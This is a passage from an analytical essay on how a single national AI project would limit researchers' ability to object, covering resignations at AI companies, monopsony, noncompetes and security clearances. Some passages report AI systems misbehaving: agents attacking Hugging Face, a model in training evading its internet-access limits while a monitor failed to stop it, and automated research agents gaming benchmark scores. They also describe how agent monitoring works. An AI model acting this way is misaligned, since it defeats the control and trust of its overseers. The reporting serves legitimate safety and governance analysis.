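A rival helps a dissenter only if it behaves better than the company she is leaving. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese blogger's account of recent resignations, reports that Coxon, who trained models, worked at OpenAI from 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later. *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (Financial Express, 2026) quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, and that people at Anthropic understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first".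 Moving to a rival, which a sole project would make impossible, had not solved his problem. His position was much like that of Hirschman's unhappy customers, who move from one poor supplier to the next.

Engels and Benton went to METR, which does not build frontier models. METR exists partly because Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the research centre it grew out of. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research analysed more than 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. Outside groups with those skills could survive the creation of a sole project, provided it let them see its records. But a researcher who left a sole project for an outside evaluator would not have the reassurance Engels had when he joined METR, knowing that two companies had just tried to hire him.

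### November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board had a duty to the organisation's mission rather than to investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told three directors that Altman should not "have the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a summary of an *Atlantic* article that drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. The directors had already found that Altman had not been open with them about several matters, including a breach of the procedures of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release.

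On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, telling the public only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Over the weekend Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Fortune (2025) reports that the board gave way within five days under pressure from employees and investors. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) states that three directors who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

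The threat met both conditions for success in the bargaining example above. The directors would have lost almost the whole company by refusing, and they had good reason to believe that the staff would go. The staff would have given up little by leaving, because they would have kept doing the same work for the same chief executive at a richer employer. Many also had a financial stake in the outcome, because a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company staying intact.

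A signature did not necessarily reflect a judgment about safety, because staff signed quickly and knew little about the board's reasons. Brundage was among the first to sign, but when he left the following year he said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI. At least one other signatory had second thoughts after learning more.

It is open to dispute whether the staff defeated a safety decision. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. No one knows whether OpenAI would have been safer without him, either. Still, directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge a safety declaration. These directors tried to act on that problem and lost their posts.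 The staff had shown that they could overrule the people responsible for checking the company.

The force of a mass threat to leave depends on how many people join it, and most employees at an AI company do not work on safety. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term risks of AGI, which would have been about 4 per cent of the staff in November 2023. If all 30 had threatened to resign over a premature safety declaration, their threat would have had far less force than that of the 700 employees who threatened to leave that month.

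This is a serious argument for a sole project. No other company would have comparable work, so the project's overseers could probably dismiss a reckless chief executive without the staff following him elsewhere, though they could dismiss a careful one just as easily.

### The departures of 2024

Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16 during 2024, as researchers such as Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu left after Leike and Sutskever. John Schulman, a co-founder, also left. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and that he thought people were "sort of individually giving up". OpenAI meanwhile grew to about 1,700 employees, so if his estimate is right, the share of staff working on AGI safety fell from roughly 4 per cent to 1 per cent in about a year. He counted only people concerned with AGI, and others at the company worked on making its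 current models safe.

OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in the month Leike resigned. It also announced a committee to make recommendations on safety and security, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. The company was under heavy criticism, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the resignations caused these changes. The evidence is stronger when those who resigned wanted the change and nothing else readily explains it. Leike had complained about the company's priorities, and his team had never received the 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power it was promised. The committee did not restore the team or give it that computing power.

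Kokotajlo's own departure passes this test much better, though it changed the rules for people who leave rather than any decision about a model. He refused to sign the agreement not to criticise OpenAI that the company required of departing staff, and it dropped the terms after he told a journalist about them.

The departures also did harm inside OpenAI. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was acceptable to publish. He warned those who stayed against groupthink. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company thought rigorous debate about risks was crucial. Kokotajlo was not a neutral witness, but his account fits Hirschman's prediction that an organisation loses its most worried members first. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann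 LeCun would see less harm in that loss, because they thought the safety community exaggerated the danger.

Kokotajlo believed he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, but regretted not leaving sooner. Brundage's farewell message gave colleagues a reason to stay and argue. He wrote that people almost always overestimate how much raising a concern will hurt them, and that his colleagues had an obligation to speak up. Brundage himself left because he wanted more freedom to publish. When he left, OpenAI broke up the AGI readiness team he had advised and moved its members to other teams.

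### Coxon's resignation and what followed

On 8 September 2026, Coxon explained his resignation in a series of posts that accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Pfeiffer and Huo, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*). The next day he told an interviewer that the decision "was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped."

The effect on colleagues was immediate. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by The Straits Times, quotes a message its reporters saw on Anthropic's internal chat, in which an employee wrote that Coxon had voiced "what we've all been saying". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Julie Steele of OpenAI called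 for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind posted that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Six of the reporters' sources said some staff were urging executives to pause development.

*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that Coxon's resignation prompted others to speak publicly. Benton explains that he had already left two weeks before and planned to write about it at some point, but that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. Engels had also left in August and gave his reasons on 12 September. Publicity turned private exits into public ones, much as it did when East Germans saw each other leaving on television.

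The companies responded within days. On 9 September Anthropic endorsed a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace releases, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for safety rules that outside auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him.

Coxon's resignation may have led the companies to speak sooner, but there were other causes. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and employees of three companies had already met to discuss what to do about it. The 3,800-word essay that appeared four days after the resignation could have been a response to it, or its author could already have been preparing it. The attack alone gave executives a strong reason to speak about caution. The attack and the long argument inside the companies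 seem to have influenced what they said more than the resignation did.

Promises are also a weak measure of restraint. 不懂经 summarises a *New York Magazine* article of 5 October in which eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind explained why they left. Their reasons included loss of control over AI, military work and the belief that they could study unemployment better from outside. Staff complained that leaders listened carefully and promised to change, but did not act. People who have given up on a company are more likely than those who stayed to describe it that way, but if their complaint is accurate, we should expect chief executives to express concern even when they do not act on it.

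David Robinson knew more than most departing employees about how safety declarations reach the public, because he had led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports. According to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, he supervised these reports for 12 major launches and also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI assesses risks from advanced models. In early October he explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned.

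His essay attacked "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing with the systems' capabilities. He could point to a case in which a model in training got round limits on its internet access, and a monitor alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as it should have. He wanted AI companies to borrow practices from fields such as nuclear power, where engineers build in backup systems so that one mistake does not become a disaster.

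According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when necessary. The company was defending steps it had taken or already begun, and it did not say that Robinson's departure had changed any of them. His colleagues had lost the person who wrote their safety reports. That same year, the company's head of safety also left, and it dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

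Robinson admitted that a resignation like his had become "something of a cliché". Each departure is less surprising than the one before, so the public may pay less attention even when the person leaving knows more. Vague warnings lose their effect faster. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when Sharma left Anthropic in February, he announced that "the world is in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving. Outsiders could do little with that, whereas Robinson told them of a faulty safeguard they could ask about.

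### Objecting without leaving

Staff can also act together and keep their jobs. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI employees from different companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in favour of a slowdown. Its language spread to Amodei, who called his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and to Altman, who told OpenAI's staff that he was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories. Altman hoped such voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. Anthropic's later six-week delay in pre-training was at least a step in the direction the signatories wanted. The letter might have contributed, but so might the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, which both came between the letter and the delay.

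The companies had reasons to go no further. They feared that agreeing to pause together would break antitrust law, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, and Chinese developers were producing competitive models. A letter does not remove any of these obstacles, and signing one may have become too easy to impress executives. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

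Collective objection at Google has had mixed results. In 2018 employees campaigned against Project Maven, in which the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Andrias credits the campaign with this result in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*. This is a good inference because the staff made a specific demand and got it. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse all classified military work. Google went ahead with a deal that lets the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful use", as Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over the deal, but it stayed in place. The company's AI staff in Britain voted to unionise.

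Six other companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, made similar agreements with the Pentagon, so a refusal by Google would not have kept AI out of classified work. Anthropic refused to sign without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the government then labelled it a supply chain risk. An employee who wanted an employer with a stricter position could therefore find one, which would not be possible in a sole project, but she could not prevent the work from being done elsewhere.

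Tech workers have lost power to their employers in recent years, especially because of AI, according to the introduction to Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026). Lovely argues that frontier researchers are an exception, close to the height of their influence because companies can't yet train better models without them. But their work is meant to automate jobs like their own, and if they succeed, their threats to leave would no longer worry their employers.

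Some organisers want to use that influence while it lasts. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned, and encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues for going further. On its reading of American labour law, even two employees acting together over working conditions are already protected. Staff who strike over a safety question unrelated to their conditions are not protected, but companies would hesitate to dismiss dozens of researchers worth tens of millions of dollars each.

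The blog's more original proposal is for staff to coordinate across companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers order a model design that makes the system's reasoning harder to monitor, on the grounds that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. Organised staff at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike against the same design. If they agreed, neither company would have to fear that the other would build it first. The blog argues that unions face less antitrust scrutiny than companies that make such deals, so staff might negotiate a slowdown that their employers could not. Nobody has tried this with a frontier model. It would also require a majority, or at least enough indispensable people, to care more about safety than about finishing first. The OpenAI staff who organised so effectively in November 2023 did so to get their chief executive back.

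### Does leaving make the race worse?

People who leave an AI company over safety can add to the danger that worried them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI at the frontier, and Sutskever founded another developer. Each new company needs money, staff and models good enough to give it influence, so founders who left to be careful may come under the same pressure to hurry. Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He writes that many of the safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

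The charge is strongest against people who start companies. Someone who joins an existing rival also brings it useful knowledge, but does not add a competitor. Coxon worked on making models more capable and then left the industry, so his departure slowed Anthropic if it affected its speed. Benton and Engels took their skills to an organisation that checks developers.

Even for Anthropic, the charge of speeding up the race is hard to prove, because no one can observe the industry without it. Google was already in the field, and OpenAI would have had other reasons to hurry. Anthropic has also done some of what its founders presumably left to do. It gave Leike a place to continue his research and refused military terms that others accepted. But Coxon reports that its staff understand the danger and race anyway, because they believe no one else will act responsibly.

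Safety researchers who quit without changing their company can still improve the industry if they move to an employer that applies their standards. Their departure can also leave the most careless company with fewer critics, without changing its plans. OpenAI's AGI safety staff shrank by almost half in 2024, while Anthropic gained one of the team's leaders. Whether this made the public safer depended largely on which of the two companies would build the more dangerous system first.

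## How would a single employer weaken the power to object?

Jan Leike could take his work from OpenAI to Anthropic because Anthropic could hire him. Such moves are common. In August, Fortune (2026) published figures from Zeki, which tracks AI talent, on researchers and advanced engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months. Of these, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. If DeepMind had been a sole project, those 60 per cent would have had to stay, go abroad or do something else.

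Most of the researchers who left DeepMind probably didn't leave over safety. But its losses of researchers grew while it was tightening its rules on what they could publish, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the company less attractive. If they are right, some people left over limits on what they could publish. A sole project could impose the same limits without losing anyone to a competitor.

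### Monopsony and pay

The economist Joan Robinson introduced the term monopsony in her 1933 book *The Economics of Imperfect Competition*. She showed that an employer with no competitors for its workers will pay them less than their work is worth to it. Alan Manning, whose 2003 book *Monopsony in Motion* revived the subject, asked what would happen if an employer cut wages by one cent. In the textbook competitive market, every worker would leave at once. In reality most would stay, so nearly every employer has a little of the power Robinson described.

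Economists measure this power by the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, the percentage by which a firm's workforce would grow if it raised pay by 1 per cent. Suppose a sole project employs 100 researchers at $1 million each, and the elasticity is 4. To recruit one more researcher, it has to raise pay by a quarter of 1 per cent, or $2,500. If it pays everyone the same, the other 100 get the raise too, which costs $250,000, so the new researcher costs about $1.25 million in total. The project stops hiring when the value of the last researcher's work, her marginal product, equals what she costs. Her wage of $1 million is then 20 per cent below her marginal product.

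If the elasticity is 1, the project has to raise pay by 1 per cent to get one more person. That costs $1 million in raises for the others, so the new researcher costs $2 million and receives half of it. The general rule is:

(marginal product − wage) ÷ wage = 1 ÷ elasticity

*Monopsony power in the labor market* uses the left-hand side as its preferred measure of an employer's power and interprets it as the percentage raise workers would get if that power disappeared. In the example, the raise would be 25 per cent with an elasticity of 4 and 100 per cent with an elasticity of 1.

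Employers can gain power over workers when there are few employers, when workers care about things other than pay, or when workers have trouble finding out about other jobs. A researcher who will only work for a company she considers responsible already has few employers to choose from, and a sole project would reduce the number to one for everybody in frontier research. An engineer who would be as happy in finance or chip design could still leave if she disliked the terms. A researcher who wants above all to make frontier AI safe would have no comparable job to go to, so the project would have the most power over the people whose warnings it most needed.

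This power would be hard to detect from salaries. *Monopsony Makes it Big* warns against inferring elasticities from the gap between pay and marginal product, or the reverse, because firms set wages in different ways. The example assumes equal pay, but AI companies often negotiate pay with each researcher. A project that did so could pay a few stars enormous sums and still have great power over everyone else.

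### What a generous employer would still control

A sole project might well pay generously, especially if a government wanted the best people and had plenty of money, but that would not make it safer to object. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that workers behave better when their firm pays more than they could get elsewhere, because they have more to lose if they are sacked. If a researcher earns $2 million and her next best job pays $200,000, dismissal costs her $1.8 million a year, and every raise increases that loss. Robinson's theory explains how an employer with no rivals can underpay its staff, but a dissenter has to fear the gap between her present job and the next one, which can be largest when she is very well paid.

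Apart from any loss of pay, a researcher who left a sole project would no longer be able to study the best models. At present, a researcher who changes companies keeps working with models of about the same quality. In March 2026 the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

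She would also lose computing power. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Anthropic considers the figure conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Even 6 per cent is probably more than a university could offer. And she would lose colleagues who know how the model was built and can tell her when a surprising result is only a bug.

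### Where a dissenter could go

The value of each alternative depends on what the researcher wants. The table, which is entirely inference, ranks them from best to worst for someone who wants to keep checking frontier systems.

| Outside option | What she could still do | What she would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluator | Test the project's models if it agrees, and publish some of the results | Any part in the decision, and all access if the project changes its mind |
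| Government testing body | Test models and advise officials | Freedom to publish, and independence if the same government runs the project |
| University | Publish, teach and study how models work in general | The newest models and most of her computing power |
| Independent work on open or older models | Publish whatever she likes | Her salary, her colleagues and direct evidence about the newest system |
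| Foreign project | Frontier work of every kind | Possibly her freedom to return home; for most people, law or conscience would rule it out |

Outside evaluators can examine a company's safety claims and publicly disagree with them. From August to October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which is the kind of disagreement a dissenting employee would want to be able to voice in public.

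Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and according to the report, it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them rested on the removed evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. A sole project would have no domestic competitors, but it could give the same reason about foreign ones.

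The evaluators also need the developers' consent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access to their models. If one of them shut METR out, that company would look worse than the others, and METR could still test the others' models. A sole project that shut METR out would leave it with no current domestic frontier model to test, and a researcher who had joined METR would be little better off than one at a university.

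Working on open models, which anyone can download and run, is a weaker alternative than it appears. In *Our latest work*, a list of its research, Epoch AI put the lag between open models and the best closed ones at four months in May 2026, and Stanford HAI put the performance gap at 3.3 per cent in March, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. A researcher could do useful work four months behind, but these figures cover only models that the public can use, and companies have better ones that they haven't released. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at released models could believe that, apart from one jump, progress had not accelerated, but that METR's results from internal models make this hard to maintain. A researcher who left could therefore be wrong about the issue she had resigned over.

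The lag would probably grow, too. With a sole project at home, the only new open models near the frontier would come from foreign firms such as China's DeepSeek. She could study them, but what she learned might not apply to the project's own system.

### Noncompete agreements

Noncompete agreements, which bar employees from working for a competitor for some time after they leave, already keep some researchers from joining rivals. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes DeepMind using these agreements to keep people, especially those working on its Gemini models, from joining companies such as OpenAI or Microsoft for months. Some senior researchers had to spend a full year on "garden leave", when they are paid but may not work. Google defended its terms as standard.

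It is unclear how many DeepMind researchers have such terms now. So many people moved from DeepMind to its competitors in the year to August 2026 that the agreements cannot have stopped most of them, though they may have delayed some. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where nearly all employee noncompetes are void.

Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed about 11,500 American workers in 2014 and found that roughly one in five had a noncompete. These workers were less likely to change jobs, and when they did, they were more likely to go to a firm that did not compete with their old one. Both patterns were equally strong in states where courts would not enforce the agreement. Many workers had turned down a competitor's offer because of their noncompete, especially if they believed their employer would sue. This was a survey, so the difference in job changes may arise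 because firms ask for noncompetes from people who would have stayed anyway.

Hawaii's 2015 ban on noncompetes for technology workers gives stronger evidence. Starr and another group of colleagues found that these workers then changed jobs 11 per cent more often, and that pay for new hires rose by 4 per cent. Monopsony theory predicts both results when workers gain access to more employers.

But these studies measured movement and pay, not whether people who could move more easily also objected more, so they can't show that having fewer employers reduces dissent. They do give a reason to expect that dissenters in a sole project would overestimate how trapped they were, as the workers Starr studied did when they obeyed agreements that no court would enforce. A legal ban on noncompetes would not help these dissenters much, because it protects the right to join a competitor and a sole project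 would have none.

### Job security and speaking up

Research on ordinary workplaces has come closer to measuring dissent. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when unemployment insurance in the United States became much more generous, so that losing a job cost workers less, workers made more safety complaints to the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints had merit. The increase was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls.

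According to an abstract for a seminar on the same research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by an estimated 36.9 per cent. The published article may use a different figure, and this one is extrapolated from a change in benefits to a degree of protection that no worker has ever had.

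American unemployment insurance generally pays people who lose their jobs, not people who resign. Higher benefits therefore reduced the income lost through dismissal but made it no easier to leave in protest. The extra complaints came from protection against the consequences of dismissal, not from mobility. This is encouraging because a sole project could offer such protection even without a rival employer. However, the estimate may not apply there, because benefits replace part of a wage for a few months, while a researcher dismissed from a sole project would no longer be able to work in her field.

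*Why Is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* is closer to her situation, because it examines how people behave when other jobs are scarce. When unemployment rises, a larger share of the harassment charges filed with the American authorities has merit, which suggests that people with weaker or less clear-cut cases keep quiet. The share also rose after North Carolina cut its unemployment benefits in 2013. The inference is indirect, since nobody can count the complaints that people never made. It is also hard to separate the effect of mobility from that of fear, because a shortage of jobs makes leaving harder and dismissal more frightening.

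Workers can reasonably fear losing their jobs for reporting problems. Jan Boone, Jan van Ours and colleagues found that workers in Austria who reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs later. Workers who thought their firm might soon dismiss people reported fewer moderate injuries.

Unions offer a test of protection that does not depend on being able to change jobs. In 1980 Richard Freeman analysed several large American surveys and found that pay did not fully explain why union members resigned less often than other workers. He attributed much of the difference to grievance procedures, through which a worker can challenge a manager's decision and often take it to an independent arbitrator. Union members also tended to report lower job satisfaction. Freeman and James Medoff thought this was because unions encourage people to complain about a bad job instead of leaving it. Another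 possible explanation is that unions form in worse workplaces.

If Freeman and Medoff were right, job protection made union members speak up, since their contracts usually forbid dismissal without good cause. But the protection was incomplete. David Lewin and Richard Peterson found that workers who had filed grievances later received worse performance ratings and fewer promotions than colleagues who had not. A manager who can't dismiss a safety researcher could still move her to duller work or stop inviting her to meetings.

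This research supports a narrower claim than the one Hirschman made. People object more when dismissal would harm them less, but there is little evidence that the ability to resign makes them object more or makes managers listen. None of these researchers studied workers with only one possible employer; an Austrian factory worker who loses her job can look for work at another factory. If the fear of a few months without work is enough to silence some people, the fear of permanent exclusion from a profession should silence more. A sole project would probably suppress objections mainly by making dismissal worse.

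### Can the researchers refuse to work?

The project would also depend on its researchers. If one employer needs a few hundred experts who cannot practise their profession anywhere else, each side has bargaining power over the other. Economists call this bilateral monopoly. Their theory does not predict a single outcome, because that depends on which side can hold out longer. A union can win higher pay from a monopsonist without causing job losses, since the employer was paying less than the work was worth.

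Researchers could try to bargain over safety in the same way. They would not need a believable threat to resign, which the trapped researcher in the bargaining example lacked, because they could stay and decline to do a particular task. Suppose that 40 people know how to run the tests for a safety declaration and that 10 of them are needed to finish on time. The declaration would be late only if at least 31 refused. An employer with no rivals could therefore ignore refusals from up to three quarters of them.

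If safety staff refuse to test a system, managers in a hurry may be tempted to release it with fewer tests. Their refusal only works if the rules forbid managers from declaring the system ready without them. The engineers who train the models could stop the project much more directly, but they are less likely to be worried enough to do it.

A strike by American air traffic controllers shows how badly such a refusal can go. About 13,000 of them walked out in August 1981, demanding better pay and shorter hours. They had trained for years, and the federal government was almost the only employer in the country that could use their skills. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them and banned them from coming back, and the ban lasted until 1993. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had not joined the strike kept a reduced service going. Although controllers were scarce,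 the government was willing to accept fewer flights until it had trained replacements.

The law supported the government, because federal employees cannot legally strike. Staff in a state-run AI project would probably face the same ban. Employees of a single surviving company would have more freedom to strike, though perhaps not purely over safety.

Google DeepMind is a milder warning. The company kept its Pentagon deal even though it badly needed its researchers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that it had missed three deadlines for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model and was losing prominent researchers. But the staff who objected to the deal had mostly signed letters, and a strike by the people working on Gemini might have ended differently.

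### Automating the researchers

Lovely's warning that researchers are helping to automate their own jobs applies to strikes as well as resignations. If AI agents did most of the testing in the example above, so that two people could do what now takes 10, stopping the testing would require 39 of the 40 to refuse.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far this has gone. In September 2026 its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its own model, Claude, performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude had reached AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises, in 26 per cent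 of the work, up from below 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning Claude was at least collaborating with people, and none was at AL5.

The index is a prototype that Anthropic built from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for measuring how much of this work AI leads, and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean that staff have lost 26 per cent of their bargaining power, because at AL4 a person still has to supervise and can refuse.

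Automation may be making researchers more powerful for now. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. Most of this came from AI helping researchers, not from AI working alone. If a researcher gets twice as much done with Claude's help, the company loses twice as much work when she stops. The Decoder reported in June that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, so a refusal by reviewers would matter most.

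Safety research may be easier to automate than this suggests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten known kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They gave teams of five Claude agents a set of benchmarks for each fault and up to 48 hours to invent and test training methods. Each method had to improve several benchmarks without making the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

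For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults the people worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the chips they trained on, and the people cost $150 an hour.

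The contest favored the agents. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, which is how the agents made progress, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison, and they say researchers at frontier companies might have done better. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

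The most important limit is that people had already identified each fault the agents worked on and found a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues list unknown or rare faults as a way automated safety research could fail, because an agent can't improve its score on a benchmark that doesn't exist. A researcher who objects to a safety declaration is often saying that something is missing from the tests, and this experiment did not automate that part of her work.

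A dissenting researcher could lose most of her bargaining power while her judgement remained valuable. A sole project that used agents to fix known faults could keep to its schedule without her, even if she had noticed a fault that no one else had. Its leaders would still have good reason to listen to her, but she could no longer delay the project by withdrawing her work.

Automation would also leave fewer people able to notice problems. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review, and that staff see about 50 of the most serious. This may be the only practical way to watch some 30,000 agents at once, but it means that very few employees ever look at the raw evidence.

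Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes a scenario in which people still set the direction of research but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. A sole project of that size would depend heavily on each of its staff, and 100 people who know one another could organise easily. But its leaders would have chosen those 100 from everyone in the country who wanted to do frontier research, and could leave out anyone with a record of objecting.

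## What does a security clearance do to a dissenter's choices?

If a sole project did classified work, a government would have to clear its researchers first, and could later end a researcher's job by withdrawing her clearance, even if her managers wanted to keep her. This would mainly affect a project that a state ran or paid for, since a private company with no classified work needs no clearances. American law matters most because most of the leading AI companies are American.

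Most people who train and test commercial AI models work without a clearance today, but those who support the Pentagon's classified use of the models need one. When OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, it said that cleared engineers and cleared safety researchers would take part. AI companies don't routinely publish how many of their staff hold clearances.

### Getting a clearance and losing it

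An agency or government contractor must sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance. Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) allows this only if the job has a demonstrated, foreseeable need for classified information. The applicant must pass a background investigation and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Officials may then grant her access only if doing so is clearly consistent with national security, and they must resolve any doubt against her.

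Normally only U.S. citizens qualify for a clearance. An agency can give limited access to a foreigner with special expertise, but only to information that the United States would release to her own country, and only if officials can investigate the last ten years of her life. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, so a cleared project would exclude some potential dissenters before they could learn anything they might object to.

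Agencies must end a researcher's access to classified information when her work no longer requires it. The order makes that decision conclusive, so she can't appeal it. Managers who wanted her out of an argument could therefore move her to other work without ever calling her a security risk. Her record would stay clean, and if she needed access again, the same employer could usually restore it without a new investigation, provided the last one was no more than five years old.

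Officials can also suspend a clearance while they investigate a concern. The researcher then has to stop classified work at once, and her employer may reassign or dismiss her, according to National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*.

Revocation is a finding that she is not fit to hold a clearance. She is entitled to a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits, and to the documents behind it. She can hire a lawyer at her own expense, reply in writing, appear in person and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. According to ClearanceJobs' *due process for denying or revoking security clearance* (2020), the details vary between agencies. An agency head can make the final decision personally, or withhold any of these steps by certifying that providing it would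 damage national security. The executive order that sets out these steps creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

Contractors' staff have somewhat better protection because of a case brought by William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and senior executive at a Navy contractor. He lost his clearance in 1953 over alleged links to communists, partly on the word of informants he could not question. He found no other work in aviation and became a draughtsman at about a quarter of his old salary. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had authorised a procedure that kept him from questioning his accusers. President Eisenhower responded with an order that gave contractors' staff a hearing and, with some exceptions, the right to cross-examine witnesses. According to ClearanceJobs, this order and Clinton's are both still in force. A researcher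 in a sole project run by a contractor would therefore probably get a fuller hearing than one employed by the government.

### Need to know

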